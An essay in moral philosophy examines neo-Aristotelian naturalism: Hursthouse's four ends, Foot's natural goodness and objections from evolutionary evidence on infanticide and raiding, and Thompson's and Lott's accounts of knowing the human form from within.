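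Her harder case is the impersonal benevolence she associates with the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that we should give equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. Someone with this trait would care no more for her own child than for a stranger's, and would not favour human beings over other animals simply because they are human. Hursthouse sees no obvious threat to the individual's survival or enjoyment, but she doubts that the trait would serve the continuation of the species or the functioning of the group as well as ordinary benevolence does. Human beings depend on particular adults to look after them as children and teach them the virtues. She asks defenders of impersonal benevolence to suggest how creatures that cared nothing for their own children or for each other's company could still bring up the next generation, let alone bring it up to be impersonally benevolent.

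This puts the burden of proof on the defenders without refuting them. They can reply that impartial people would still have good reason to look after their own children, since parents usually know their children best and are closest to them. Hursthouse's challenge is effective against people who have lost all special affection, but less so against people who keep it and refuse to let it decide how they spend their money or treat animals. Given these limits, she is right to present her verdict as tentative.

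Copp and Sobel argue that Hursthouse's reasoning has a disturbing consequence. Suppose we met creatures that were as rational and as nice as we are, but not human. If exploiting them made human life go better, it would apparently be a moral defect in us not to exploit them fully. Hursthouse could answer that we can't rightly see such exploitation as something we have reason to do, but that answer wouldn't rely on the four ends.

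### Repairs at sea

An immoralist could dispute the case for honesty at every step. He may say that a practised liar can fool most people most of the time, and that true friendship is a myth because everyone is out for himself. Hursthouse doesn't think surveys could settle the matter. His claims and hers are both what she calls "ethical but non-evaluative beliefs about human nature and how human life goes". These are beliefs about facts, but people's upbringing and experience of living with others shape what they take the facts to be, so a cynic and a trusting person may draw different conclusions from the same betrayal.

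For this reason Hursthouse agrees with McDowell that nobody can test the virtues from a neutral point of view. We have to start from the ethical outlook we grew up with and test parts of it against other parts. To explain why this isn't viciously circular, she borrows an image from Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher of science. Sailors who can never put into port have to repair their ship at sea, and they can replace any plank as long as they stand on others while they do it.

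This method can overturn much of a moral outlook. Hursthouse traces our disagreement with our sexist ancestors to their false beliefs about the nature of women, which we can now correct. She also argues that upbringing must be able to shape appetite, since cultures differ enormously in what they find delicious or disgusting, a fact anyone can verify whatever their morals. She uses this against the view, which some people hold about sexual desire, that reason can only restrain it and never educate it. Every part of our outlook might eventually be replaced, and our descendants might condemn the whole of it, although Hursthouse adds that they might find it too strange to call right or wrong.

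People revising their ethical beliefs also need some idea of what a sound set of beliefs is, or they won't know which ones to change. On Settegast's reading, the four ends supply this guidance. Without them, people could make their beliefs consistent just by giving up the decent ones. The method still offers little to the immoralist, who may start with different beliefs and feel no need to revise them.

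### Courage among the Crow

If each society starts from its own outlook, Hursthouse seems to face the relativism she wanted to avoid. Duclos, in *Relativism and Action-Guidance in Hursthouse's Virtue Ethics*, argues that she can escape it only by making the virtues useless as guides to action. People can act on "Do the courageous thing" only if their culture has already specified what courage requires. He thinks the four ends don't specify this because they belong to no particular culture.

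His main example comes from *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear's study of the Crow, a Native American people. Before the United States confined them to a reservation in the late nineteenth century, a Crow man knew what courage required. He might steal an enemy's horse, take a weapon from a living enemy, or plant a ceremonial stick on the battlefield and defend it with his life. On the reservation, stealing a horse was only a crime and no longer an act of courage.

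Duclos makes a similar argument about pain. A young Crow man would spend several days alone in the wilderness without food, waiting for the Great Spirit to contact him in a dream. A modern American community that urged its children to do this might face charges of child abuse, yet Americans let children get hurt in wrestling and football. Duclos concludes that "characteristic freedom from pain" has no definite meaning apart from a culture's view of which pains are acceptable.

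He is right that nobody could derive the Crow code of courage from four general ends, but Hursthouse never tries to. She starts with the virtues people already have and uses the ends to examine them. The Crow's history suggests how this could work. Stealing horses was once part of how the Crow fought their enemies and won honour, but after the move it mostly led to prison. Someone using the four ends could explain why stealing horses was no longer courageous, even though people needed courage as much as before.

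Relativism could still arise later. Two societies could each revise their outlook carefully, serve the four ends reasonably well, and still disagree about how much solitude or hardship is good for a child. Hursthouse can say that both ways of life are good if people in each can rightly see reason to live as they do. But when one society condemns what the other admires, the four ends may be too imprecise to show that either is mistaken.

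### Do the four ends do any work?

Copp and Sobel's most serious objection concerns the word "rightly". Hursthouse found the four ends by studying creatures whose nature determines how they should live. She then denies that human nature determines how we should live, so it is unclear why the same ends should apply to us. Copp and Sobel pose a dilemma by supposing that Singer's impersonal benevolence fails to serve the four ends. If it follows that we have no good moral reason to adopt it, then our nature does determine how we should live. If it doesn't follow, impersonal benevolence might be good anyway, and the appeal to human nature has no role in judging it. That leaves only the advice to do what we can rightly see reason to do, which, they write, "is not a theory".

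Two of Hursthouse's examples show how she combines reasons and ends. An atheist who grants that piety fosters the four ends still won't call it a virtue, because she thinks pious people act on bad reasons. A drifter who never forms lasting ties may see no point in loyalty. If she reflects on what loyalty does for social groups, she may come to see that loyal people have good reasons, and that these are reasons for her too. Thinking about the ends can therefore help change someone's mind about a trait, but the example doesn't explain why the good of social groups should matter to a drifter.

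The virtue ethicist Julia Annas has suggested that on Hursthouse's view human nature limits practical reason as a stubborn material limits a craftsman. Settegast objects that a limit on what we can achieve doesn't make any reason better or worse. He suggests instead that the four ends make ethical reasons intelligible. A father who gets up at night to feed his baby is thinking about the baby, not the continuance of the species. Yet we understand his child's hunger as a reason because we understand, without having to say so, that human lives involve survival, offspring, pleasure, pain and company. Settegast compares the ends to what Wittgenstein called hinge propositions, which people must take for granted for their arguments to make sense. His suggestion would also explain why the hand-clasping duty in Foot's example is so baffling.

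This is the most promising account of what the ends are for, since it explains why the drifter can't dismiss them as facts about other animals. But it weakens the test. Singer's view is intelligible because he appeals to suffering, which everyone recognises as a reason. We can understand a reason and still wonder whether it is a good one or how much it should count. If the ends only show which considerations make sense as reasons, Hursthouse can't use them to rule out impersonal benevolence.

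The philosopher John Hare raises a related difficulty, which Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, Section 4.4.2, "Good Roots and Good Wolves"* summarises. He says the four ends don't explain why some dispositions to pursue them are good and others bad. A gangster may devote himself to the survival, comfort and solidarity of his family and gang. Hursthouse would say he lacks justice and charity, but to show that these are virtues she needs a "social group" that includes his victims. Duclos observes that most people care about a narrower circle, which he calls "me and mine", and asks why the continuance of the whole species should be part of any one person's flourishing.

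### Can one life serve all four ends?

The way wolves live determines how much danger a wolf should face for the pack. Human beings have no such fixed balance between the four ends, because they can question any balance they find. The ends can therefore conflict, and Hursthouse gives them no weights. She requires only that a trait serve them jointly.

Brown considers a woman who chooses celibacy for the sake of unity with God, giving up children and sexual love. He asks whether her choice serves her natural ends overall, and admits that she has no formula for working this out. When ends conflict, he writes, "we just make do". In his view, the theory describes how people evaluate one another and isn't a guide to what they should do. Similarly, we can see that an oak would be a better oak with more water without concluding that we ought to water it.

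Hursthouse could reply that she never promised a decision procedure, and that people with the virtues rely on judgment. That is a fair answer about single decisions, but she also needs some idea of the weights to assess traits. A more impartial benevolence might relieve much pain but also loosen family ties. Whether it is a virtue would then depend on how much each effect matters.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that the ends could be reconciled at all. He argued that Darwin had shown that there is "no orchestral score provided from anywhere" in which human beings have a part to play. Our powers and instincts evolved for different reasons, so it would be surprising if a single way of life could satisfy them all. Williams thought the miserable record of human history supported this.

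Hursthouse answers that history can't decide the question, because people interpret it according to what they already believe about human life. Williams sees a creature at odds with itself, while she sees people who failed to flourish because they lacked the virtues. She adds that working out how to live would be pointless if nothing we did could lead to flourishing. Anyone who tries to work this out therefore already trusts that harmony is possible, much as scientists trust that the universe is intelligible. She regards this trust as part of the virtue of hope.

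This argument shows at most that we can't help hoping, not that the hope is justified. It also overstates what deliberation requires. The woman in Brown's example can think carefully about which life to choose while expecting to lose something important either way. Hursthouse's treatment of history also fits badly with her description of harmony. *Part III. Rationality*, an outline of the last part of her book, calls it a "highly contingent" fact, if it is a fact, that human nature suits the virtues. If things could have been otherwise, some evidence should count against her view, but she doesn't say what that evidence would be.

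In *Human Nature and Aristotelian Virtue Ethics* (2012), Hursthouse maintains that objections of this sort challenge ethical thought in general, not just her theory. She has a point, since most moral theories assume that people can live together tolerably well. But her theory is more vulnerable to them than some others, because it defines a virtue by its contribution to all four ends together. If no set of traits could serve all four, a utilitarian could still say which traits cause the least suffering, while Hursthouse would have to conclude that human beings have no virtues in her sense.

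## Are harmful traits good if they are typical of human beings?

Foot argues for justice from facts that suit her conclusion, such as children's long dependence on adults and people's need to rely on one another's word. But human beings also raid their neighbours and sometimes kill newborns, and some biologists think this behaviour has helped people survive and reproduce. If deep roots are good in an oak because they help oaks, it is hard to see why cruelty that helps human beings isn't good in us.

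### Woodcock's dilemma

Scott Woodcock (2006), in *Philippa Foot's Virtue Ethics Has an Achilles' Heel*, argues that Foot has no acceptable answer to the question of whether harmful traits are good if they are typical of human beings.

1. If moral goodness is natural goodness, a character trait is good when it plays the right part in the characteristic life of human beings.
2. To say what that life is, we must either describe how human beings actually get by, as we do with wolves, or leave out some of what we find because it is wrong.
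3. If we leave nothing out, some morally objectionable traits will count as good, because they help people to survive and reproduce.
4. If we leave traits out because they are wrong, we are using a moral standard that we did not get from nature.
5. So either objectionable conduct is naturally good, or Foot relies on a moral standard of the kind her theory was meant to supply.

Woodcock suspects that Foot does the latter without noticing. He thinks the problem affects every contemporary theory that starts from judgments about character.

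Woodcock's own example for the third premise, which Moosavi summarises, is hostility to outsiders. Free riders can easily exploit people who help everyone, so models of how altruism could survive tend to have altruists deal mainly with one another. Woodcock claims that the most effective ways to keep free riders out involve prejudice against people from other groups. This is awkward for Foot because she bases her case for justice on cooperation, and the prejudice would come with it.

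### If selection decides what a trait is for

The selected-effects account holds that a trait's function is whatever past selection favoured it for. On that account, critics can use Odenbaugh's dilemma to reach the same result more quickly. In *A Natural History of Rape*, Randy Thornhill and Craig Palmer considered the hypothesis that selection favoured a disposition to rape in men whom women do not choose as partners. Odenbaugh points out that if this were true, a man in this position who never raped anyone would be malfunctioning, like a heart that doesn't pump.

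Odenbaugh thinks the hypothesis is false. Nobody has shown that men differ genetically in such a disposition, and the hypothesis doesn't explain the rape of children, of men or of women past childbearing age. He also cites an estimate that only about 2 per cent of rapes lead to conception. Even so, it troubles him that the hypothesis could have been true, because nobody thinks the wrongness of rape depends on how this research turns out.

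Selection can act on customs as well as genes, but Odenbaugh argues that this doesn't help. Robert Boyd and colleagues simulated 128 groups over 2,000 time periods. Some individuals contributed to the common good, defectors did not, and punishers contributed and also punished defectors, at a loss to themselves. At the start, one group was all punishers and the other 127 were all defectors. Groups with fewer defectors tended to win conflicts, and punishment could keep cooperation common even in larger groups. If people's readiness to punish really spread in this way, Odenbaugh says, its function is partly to drive rival groups out of existence. He gives the Nuer of southern Sudan as a historical example of such competition. They could often send twice as many men on a raid as their neighbours the Dinka, and between 1820 and 1860 they took over Dinka land, killing some of the Dinka and absorbing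 others.

A simulation shows only that a process could produce a trait. Foot also rejects the selected-effects account, so Odenbaugh's argument affects only followers of hers who accept that account. Woodcock's dilemma is harder to answer, because a trait that helps people survive and reproduce now would have a function in Foot's own sense, whatever its history.

### Killing among chimpanzees and human beings

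The killing of infants in the Budongo Forest showed how hard it is to tell what "the chimpanzee" does from what some chimpanzees do. Researchers have more evidence about attacks between communities. In 2014 Michael Wilson and colleagues pooled five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee and 4 bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, of which observers had seen 58, inferred 41 and suspected 53. Males made up 92 per cent of the attackers and 73 per cent of the victims. About two-thirds of the killings were attacks on members of another community, and attackers typically outnumbered their victims by eight to one.

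The team wanted to know whether chimpanzees kill because it brings them food, territory or mates, or because people have disturbed them by feeding them or clearing their forests. Killing was no more common where human disturbance was greater, which counts heavily against the second explanation. Attackers far outnumbered their victims, which fits the first explanation because large parties run little risk when they attack, but the study did not show that killers leave more offspring. Among bonobos the team found only one suspected killing. Bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, so we can't settle what is characteristic of human beings by looking at either species.

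The evidence about human raiding is even more contested. In 2013 Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 lethal events that ethnographers had recorded in 21 societies of mobile foragers. Lone killers were responsible for more than half. Almost two-thirds of the events were accidents, executions within a group, or the result of family and personal quarrels. The Tiwi of northern Australia alone accounted for 69. Fry and Söderberg concluded that only a minority of the events were acts of war. Those who believe that raiding is ancient can reply that many foragers were living under colonial governments, or beside stronger neighbours, by the time anyone wrote about them. The study is good evidence against the claim that all foragers raid, but it provides little evidence about how people lived 20,000 years ago.

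In 1984, Martin Daly and Margo Wilson surveyed ethnographies of 60 societies for accounts of infanticide. They found mentions of the practice in 39 societies and descriptions of the circumstances in 35. These included serious illness or deformity in the child, the birth of twins, the lack of a father's support, and a birth too soon after the last one. Daly and Wilson argued that in most of these cases, trying to raise the child would probably fail or would endanger the parents' other children, as one would expect if natural selection had shaped parental feeling.

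The survey shows that infanticide has been widespread, though ethnographers seldom record how often it happens. The survey is weaker evidence for an evolved disposition to infanticide, because a mother who sees that she can't feed two children could decide to kill one without any special disposition to do so.

Chrisoula Andreou uses a different case in *Getting On in a Varied World* (2006). She draws on the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy's claim that parents have killed or neglected daughters where sons would give them more descendants. A photograph in Hrdy's book shows a starving baby girl beside her plump twin brother. Andreou prefers this explanation to social pressure because natural selection could also explain why the pressure exists. But dowries and inheritance rules could explain it too, and preferences for sons can change quickly. In 1990, South Korea recorded about 116 boys born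 for every 100 girls, mainly because couples aborted female fetuses. Twenty years later, it recorded about 107. Hrdy's supporters could answer that an evolved disposition would respond to new circumstances. They may be right, but her hypothesis is hard to test if it fits both the preference and its decline.

Foot's defenders can't rely on these doubts. Moosavi points out that people did not form their moral judgments by consulting evolutionary research, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if better research matched those judgments.

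### Infanticide in Foot's derivation

Suppose a woman in a foraging band gives birth in a lean season while her two-year-old is still nursing. She can probably keep only one of them alive. The procedure that showed the free-riding wolf to be defective seems to apply to her too.

1. Human beings reproduce by raising helpless children for many years, so they need to get enough children through to adulthood.
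2. Mothers do this by nursing each child for a long time. When births come too close together and food is short, parents in many societies have given up the newborn to save the older child.
3. A mother in this position should therefore give up the newborn.
4. This mother refuses, tries to feed both, and loses both. She is defective in that respect.

Many people would not condemn a mother who gave up the newborn, but the derivation implies that something is wrong with a mother who refuses to. A similar derivation would require parents to kill a healthy daughter where only sons improve the family's prospects, and nobody could excuse that as a tragic necessity.

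The conclusion also conflicts with Foot's own views about killing. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, someone is driving along a shore to rescue people from the tide. Foot thought the driver was allowed to leave one person to drown to reach five others, but not to run over one person to reach them. Killing a newborn so that its brother can have the milk is much more like running someone over than leaving someone to drown. On this derivation, a mother would be defective for refusing to do what Foot thought was forbidden.

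A defender could object to the second step by saying that infanticide is an emergency measure, no more part of the human way of life than gnawing off a trapped leg is part of a fox's. This is plausible for a famine that strikes once in a century, but less so for people who faced lean seasons and closely spaced births in every generation. Foot can't appeal to how rarely infanticide happened, since natural-historical judgments aren't statistics. If she excludes it because it is cruel, Woodcock will say that she has brought in a moral standard.

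The defender can challenge the third step with Lott's point that human nature sets a standard for how people reason and not directly for what they do. But if good reasoning were whatever reasoning best served survival and reproduction, a mother who reasoned well would reach the same conclusion. The defender therefore has to object to the first step, by denying that we should judge her by whether she raises as many children as possible to adulthood.

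### Catkins, twigs and cheats

Andreou has a further objection, which applies even if no one is ever required to act cruelly. Foot infers from the human need for justice that injustice is a defect. Andreou replies that a species may have more than one sound way of living. One kind of moth, for example, has two broods a year. The spring caterpillars eat oak catkins, the tree's drooping flowers, and grow to look like them. The summer caterpillars eat leaves and grow to look like twigs. A caterpillar's diet in its first three days determines which form it takes, and neither form is a defective version of the other.

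Human character might work the same way. Hrdy has suggested that some neglected infants develop into sociopaths because sociopathy suits a world in which nobody can be relied on. Andreou doesn't commit herself to this explanation. She claims only that showing that people need justice can't rule out such paths of development.

An individual may also behave differently as circumstances change. A mother bird may drive a predator from her nest and yet do nothing while the older chicks kill the youngest. The ornithologist David Lack found that birds that try to rear every chick don't necessarily raise the most. Andreou thinks the reasonable default is that a sound human being, too, is just in some situations and unjust in others. Millum reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of cooperation. People who always cooperate get exploited, and people who never do lose their partners, so selection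 should favour those who keep promises to friends and break them to strangers they will never meet again.

Andreou cites a 1972 experiment to show how easily behaviour varies. In it, 87.5 per cent of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 4 per cent of those who hadn't. The experiment was small, and later attempts to repeat it failed. Even if conduct does vary this easily, Andreou acknowledges that the variation might be a very common defect.

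Foot could accept the moths easily. A natural history already has to specify sex and stage of life, and it can specify the season too. Injustice is a harder case because cheats live off people who don't cheat, and a simple model shows how they can persist. Two drivers meet at a snowdrift. Each gains 4 by getting home, and clearing the road takes 2 away from a driver who does it alone, or 1 from each if they share the work. If both dig, each gets 3. If only one digs, he gets 2 and the shirker gets 4. If neither digs, both get nothing. When one driver in three is a shirker, diggers average ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 2 = 2⅔, and shirkers average ⅔ × 4 = 2⅔. Shirkers do better than diggers when they are rarer than this and worse when they are more common, so selection would preserve the mixture.

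Real animals show something similar. In almost all species where fathers help raise the young, females mate with several males, so males often care for offspring that aren't theirs. *Caring for Offspring in a World of Cheats* (Lukas 2013) describes how males' defences limit this cheating without eliminating it.

The numbers in the snowdrift model give Foot a better answer than Andreou allows. Everyone would average 3 if nobody shirked, so the drivers don't need shirkers, although they can't get rid of them. If a trait is good because people need it, it isn't good just because it persists. Andreou would have to show that injustice contributes something human life needs, and she only suggests that it might. But this answer concerns what the drivers need as a group. Foot's deer are swift because swiftness helps each deer escape, and by that standard the shirker does as well as anyone. To call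 the shirker defective, Foot has to put what people need together ahead of what works for each of them, as she did with the free-riding wolf.

### Denying that the human good is survival

Foot explicitly refused to measure the human good by survival and reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that readings like Andreou's get this wrong, and Settegast finds the same mistake in Foot's early critics generally. If they are right, the derivation about infanticide fails at its first step. A mother isn't defective for ending up with fewer living children if she was right to think that the newborn had a claim on her.

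This is a convincing account of what Foot meant, but it leaves her without the test she used for the wolf. She needs another way to tell whether killing a newborn serves the human good. She could start with the basic goods she lists in "Euthanasia", such as enough food, since a child who is killed gets none of them. But successful raiders gain food and security for their own families, and we can't tell from the list whose goods count.

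Foot might answer that the victims are human too, so human needs include theirs. But wolves kill wolves from rival packs, and nobody calls them defective for it, so sharing a life form with the victim is not enough to make the killing a defect. Some feature of human beings in particular has to explain why they should take a stranger's life into account, and Foot's answer is that they can recognise reasons.

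### Common but not characteristic

Lott develops that answer in *Moral Virtue as Knowledge of Human Form* (2012), arguing that critics wrongly expect the natural sciences to tell us what is good in human action. Human beings characteristically live by practical reason, so describing their way of life requires knowing which considerations justify which actions. A practically wise person knows this, but no one knows it simply by being a scientist. Records of raids show what raiders did and may help explain why they wanted to do it, but they don't show whether the raiders had good reason. Raiding may therefore not be part of the human life form, even if it was common.

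This shows that a survey could not refute Foot, but Moosavi objects that it does not address the other half of Woodcock's dilemma. The critics agree that decent people know it is wrong to kill a daughter for being a girl, but they ask whether this is a fact about nature. Standards of practical reasoning are no more obviously natural than moral standards are.

She proposes that Foot's followers argue from continuity. If plants and animals have a natural good, and human goodness is the same kind of thing, then human goodness is natural too, even if biologists can't say what it consists in. On this approach, biology bears on whether living things have a good at all, but not on whether courage or ruthlessness is a virtue.

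Facts about human beings can still matter more than Moosavi's proposal requires. If babies could feed themselves from birth, people would not need to be the same sort of parents, and if everyone could read minds, people might have little use for promises. A wise person has to know such facts. But Lott's list of virtues would not change if we discovered that raiding was twice as common as anyone had thought, or that infanticide had increased the number of surviving children in every known society.

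Lott's side needs a reason to give weight to facts about dependence but not to facts about the benefits of killing. The most natural reason is that everybody depends on others, while raiders gain at someone else's expense. This distinction is principled, but it matters only to people who already think that the victims' losses count.

### Giving up the derivation

Jessy Jordan, replying to Woodcock in 2017, concedes that Foot's standard does not come from what is empirically typical of human beings. He argues that this would be a serious weakness only if she were trying to justify a particular conception of human goodness, which he thinks she was not. On this reading, Foot explains what kind of judgment we make when we call someone unjust, without trying to prove that injustice is a defect. Hlobil and Nieswandt similarly deny that Foot was telling readers how to find out which facts are reasons.

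Jordan's reply is the most consistent of the three, because it doesn't require human biology to yield the right moral conclusions. It also fits Thompson's view that the logical part of Foot's theory doesn't depend on the claim that justice is a virtue in human beings. But Foot seems to have wanted more, since her argument about promises moves from a fact about human life to a conclusion about what people should do.

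If Jordan is right, an admirer of the raiders could accept all of Foot's account of moral judgment and still insist that a good human being is merciless to outsiders. To show that the admirer is mistaken, Foot would have to argue about mercy and its place in a good life, and she could not settle that argument by describing how human beings live. Woodcock similarly concludes that what is characteristic of human beings may be good in some respects and bad in others, and that people need a further standard to tell which is which.

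## Is the human form known by observation or from within?

Lott's appeal to practical wisdom in *Moral Virtue as Knowledge of Human Form* is an evasion unless people can learn about their own life form without studying specimens. In *Apprehending Human Form*, Thompson tries to show that they can.

### Five empiricist propositions

Critics complain that Foot's theory turns ethics into a branch of biology, or that it treats wickedness as a kind of ill health. Thompson thinks these complaints rest on a rarely stated assumption that people can know about living things, including themselves, only by observing them. If that were so, the claim that justice is a virtue in human beings would be one for biologists to check. Thompson divides the assumption into five propositions and rejects them all. He calls a concept "a priori" if it doesn't come from experience.

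| The empiricist's proposition | Thompson's denial |
|---|---|
| The concept of a life form comes from experience | It is a priori, like the concept of a property or a relation |
| Concepts of particular life forms always come from observation | Human beings have an a priori concept of their own life form |
| Every thought about an individual organism depends on somebody's having observed it or its traces | People think of themselves as "I" without relying on observation |
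| Facts about an individual organism can come to light only through observation | People know some facts about themselves without observation |
| Facts about a life form can come to light only through observation | People know some general facts about the human form without observing human beings |

Thompson argues that we can't have got the concept of a life form from observation. Turnips, tarantulas, slime moulds and people have very little in common that anyone could observe, he says, yet we describe them all in the same way, by saying how the kind lives and whether an individual falls short of it. He also relies on his earlier argument that observers already need the concept to see what is in front of them, which means they can't have got it from those observations.

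The word "I" is his counterexample to the proposition about individuals. Thinking about a particular jellyfish requires some link to it, such as a sighting, a memory, a trace it has left or a name heard from others. Thinking of oneself as "I" requires no such link. A man who woke in a dark, silent room with no memory could still wonder where he was, and he would be wondering about a particular animal with a certain weight and number of teeth.

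### A concept that works like "I"

Thompson combines these two results. Someone who can think "I" and has the idea of a life form can also think "the life form I bear", and nothing in that phrase comes from observation. The phrase still refers to the human form, which has a natural history like any other.

A sceptic might object that the phrase could be empty, like "the present King of France", because the thinker may have no life form. Thompson replies that thinking is something living things do. If we ignore the life form, we have only electrochemical connections and no thought, so anyone who can raise the doubt has a life form. He therefore suggests that "human" is a simple concept that refers to the life form of whoever is thinking with it. A Martian could have a concept of the same type, but it would refer to the Martian form, just as a Martian's "I" refers to that Martian.

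This is doubtful as an account of the English word "human". Suppose a Martian foundling grew up in Leeds and never learned where he came from. If he said that human beings have 32 teeth, his neighbours would think he meant people like them, and they would surely be right. But Thompson's argument requires only the phrase "the life form I bear", which the foundling could use to refer to Martians without knowing that he was doing so.

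The foundling can refer to his life form while having nearly all the facts about it wrong, including who else has it. Thompson accepts that we can only learn by observation whether anyone else has our life form. So far, his argument answers critics who say that the concept "human" brings biology into ethics, but it doesn't establish what human beings are like.

### Hunger and the camera

To show that we know some facts without observation, Thompson starts with hunger and pain. A person can say that she is hungry without examining herself, although her hunger is as much a part of her life as her heartbeat. He then turns to Anscombe's work on intentional action. Suppose he gets up from the kitchen table to put a camera away upstairs. He knows that he is taking it upstairs before there is much to observe, since a man who leaves a table might do many things. He could be wrong, for example if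 the house has no second floor. But normally he is right, and his wife could learn the same fact a little later by seeing him on the stairs with the camera.

The general facts follow from these particular ones. Thompson argues that hunger, pain and thought, unlike a scar on the forehead, can occur in an individual only if its life form includes the capacity for them. He compares this to long division, which someone who has never learned a method of calculation can't be doing, whatever he writes down. A woman who knows that she is hungry can therefore work out that human beings get hungry, without watching anyone eat.

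This seems right for very basic powers, but it doesn't tell her how those powers should work. People with Prader–Willi syndrome, a genetic condition, feel hungry almost all the time. Someone who has it knows her hunger from within as well as anybody does, but she has to learn from other people that human hunger normally stops after a meal. This is a serious gap because Foot's theory is about standards, and someone can know that human beings act for reasons without knowing which reasons are good.

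Thompson claims only to have made an opening, "however narrow it may be", for the idea that moral knowledge is also knowledge of the human form from within. If people can know their own actions without observation, he asks, why couldn't they also know some of the norms that apply to them as human beings in that way? On his view, this knowledge would be part of the life it describes. People who know that a promise is a reason to act generally act on their promises, and so live in the way they take to be human. Some people would lack this knowledge even though it is characteristic of humans, just as some people lack teeth.

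The comparison with hunger is weakest where moral knowledge is most controversial. If someone sincerely says that she is hungry, we hardly ever have reason to doubt her. But Callicles is just as sincere when he says that the strong should take more than the weak, and on Thompson's view he is wrong about human beings. Children also learn what counts as a reason from adults whose customs vary. Thompson calls this a "very difficult problem" and leaves it for another essay. He grants that we can judge which upbringings are sound only by relying on practical judgments formed through our own upbringing and reflection.

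### Could a Martian find out that injustice is a defect?

Thompson says that a Martian scientist could learn by observation what we learn about ourselves by reflection. She might see through her telescope that human beings feel pain and act on what they think. In such cases, he writes, there are "two forms of knowledge, but not two things known". On this view, the human form is an ordinary part of the world that people can know in a special way.

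He is talking here about hunger, thought and action, and doesn't say whether the remark also covers justice. Foot imagined Martians who land in a rainforest, see that its plants and animals need a special kind of description, and so arrive at the idea of natural goodness. If moral goodness is goodness of the same kind, a patient Martian should be able to learn about it too.

She could learn a lot, since she could observe nearly everything in Anscombe's argument about why people need promises. But she would have trouble with the man who promised to publish his dying friend's poems and then threw them away, because nothing she can measure goes worse as a result. To see that he has reasoned badly, she would have to see that a promise to a dead friend is still a reason to act, and she can't learn that from her observations.

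She could ask people. They would mostly condemn the man, but in some places they would also condemn anyone who showed mercy to an enemy, and she would need to know which of these judgments to trust. Thompson compares studying a life form to studying a language. A foreign linguist can learn a grammar from the people who speak it because what competent speakers accept largely settles what is grammatical. But justice doesn't depend on what people accept. If it did, Foot would have had no grounds for objecting to a society of convinced Nazis.

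Frey (2018), in *How to Be an Ethical Naturalist*, presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If the norms of human life are objective facts about a species, it is unclear how they guide anyone deciding what to do. If people know these norms only by having virtuous dispositions, it is unclear how they could be facts that a non-human could know. She thinks a naturalist can't simply give up the idea that a Martian could learn these norms. Constructivists hold that moral facts depend entirely on our practical judgments, and a naturalist disagrees with them only if there is something about human life for an outsider to discover.

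Frey's solution comes from Aquinas. Practical reason starts from the shared goods that make up a good human life, arranges them into an idea of how to live, and applies that idea to particular situations. One of her examples suggests how this might satisfy both sides. Researchers have linked children's pretend play with their later ability to get on with others and control themselves, and a Martian could discover this. A child plays simply because playing seems worth doing. So the Martian and the child can be aware of the same good in different ways.

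This answer is promising for identifying the goods, but less convincing for weighing them against each other. The Martian could discover that people need play, friendship and food, and still not know whether a man may break a promise to a friend to get food for his family. The moral facts that the Martian can't learn may all be about how to weigh such goods.

### Virtue, upbringing and agency

We can learn some facts about human needs only by observation. Sailors with scurvy knew they were ill, but they could not tell from within that human beings need vitamin C. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave different remedies to twelve sick sailors, and the two who got oranges and lemons recovered best. Thompson himself says that doctors and dentists learn about human beings the way his expert learned about jellyfish. The philosophers who appeal to knowledge from within want instead to explain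 how we know that a sailor's need is a reason to give him an orange.

Lott's explanation is that virtue is itself a kind of knowledge of the human form. An early version appears in Lutz, Lott and colleagues' *MacIntyre Conference Proceedings* (2009). He starts from Anscombe's idea of connatural knowledge, the knowledge of what to do that someone has through having a virtue. Suppose a just woman and a merely clever man each owe Sam money. Both can say that repaying him is just. The woman reasons directly from the debt to paying it, while the man reasons that people look down on those who don't pay and that he wants to avoid being shunned. He knows what counts as just, as an alien anthropologist might, but he doesn't treat the debt itself as a reason.

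Lott then argues that the virtues make someone good as a human being, and not just as an American or as a person with certain tastes. The just woman therefore knows how a human being should act, which means she knows something about the human form. Unlike an oak, which is no worse for knowing nothing about how oaks live, a person who had no grasp of what counts as a reason would be defective.

In his reply to Lott at the conference, Bruce Ballard asked whether a novelist with a sharp eye might know the human form better than most virtuous people. He suggested Lott could answer that such a novelist still needs to observe people who are just, and misses subtleties they notice. That may be true, but the example raises the possibility that the clever man lacks a motive rather than knowledge.

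Lott also assumes that the traits we call virtues give people a true idea of the human good. An admirer of Callicles could make the same argument with ruthlessness in place of justice, and claim to know the human form through being ruthless. Lott describes what this knowledge is like in someone who has it, but gives no way to tell who does. Frey also worries about people who grow up badly, perhaps under unjust laws. If virtue is the only source of this knowledge, they seem bound to stay ignorant of their own nature, and it is hard to blame them for what they do in that ignorance.

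McDowell places less weight on the human form. He calls the habits of thought and feeling that people acquire through upbringing their "second nature", and he thinks these habits enable them to recognise reasons. Hacker-Wright's *Ethical Naturalism and the Constitution of Agency* (2012) illustrates this position with a hermit in the desert, who may agree that human beings are social animals but see no reason in this to return to society. Such facts influence only people who were brought up to care about them. McDowell accepts that people with a bad upbringing will also think it has taught them to recognise reasons. He thinks we can correct our outlook only by examining it from within, as Hursthouse's sailors repair their ship while at sea. McDowell is honest about where moral beliefs come from, but the human form has almost no role in his account.

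Hacker-Wright looks for a firmer starting point in one fact about human beings that he thinks the hermit can't set aside. To act intentionally, a person must know what he is doing without observing it, and so he must think of himself as an agent. According to Thompson, describing what a living thing is doing always involves some idea of its life form. If milk runs out through a hole in a cat's throat, we can tell that its drinking has gone wrong because we know how cats feed. Hacker-Wright concludes that anyone who acts must take agency to be normal in human beings, and must therefore regard its loss as a defect.

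He derives from this a minimal virtue that he calls "proto-justice". Everybody knows that a few swings of a baseball bat can destroy a person's ability to act. Since agency is part of the human good, such damage is bad, and actions that cause it are bad unless something outweighs this. He thinks proto-justice explains why a stranger who finds us asleep has a reason not to kill us or take our tools, but he doesn't claim that it could settle a question like abortion.

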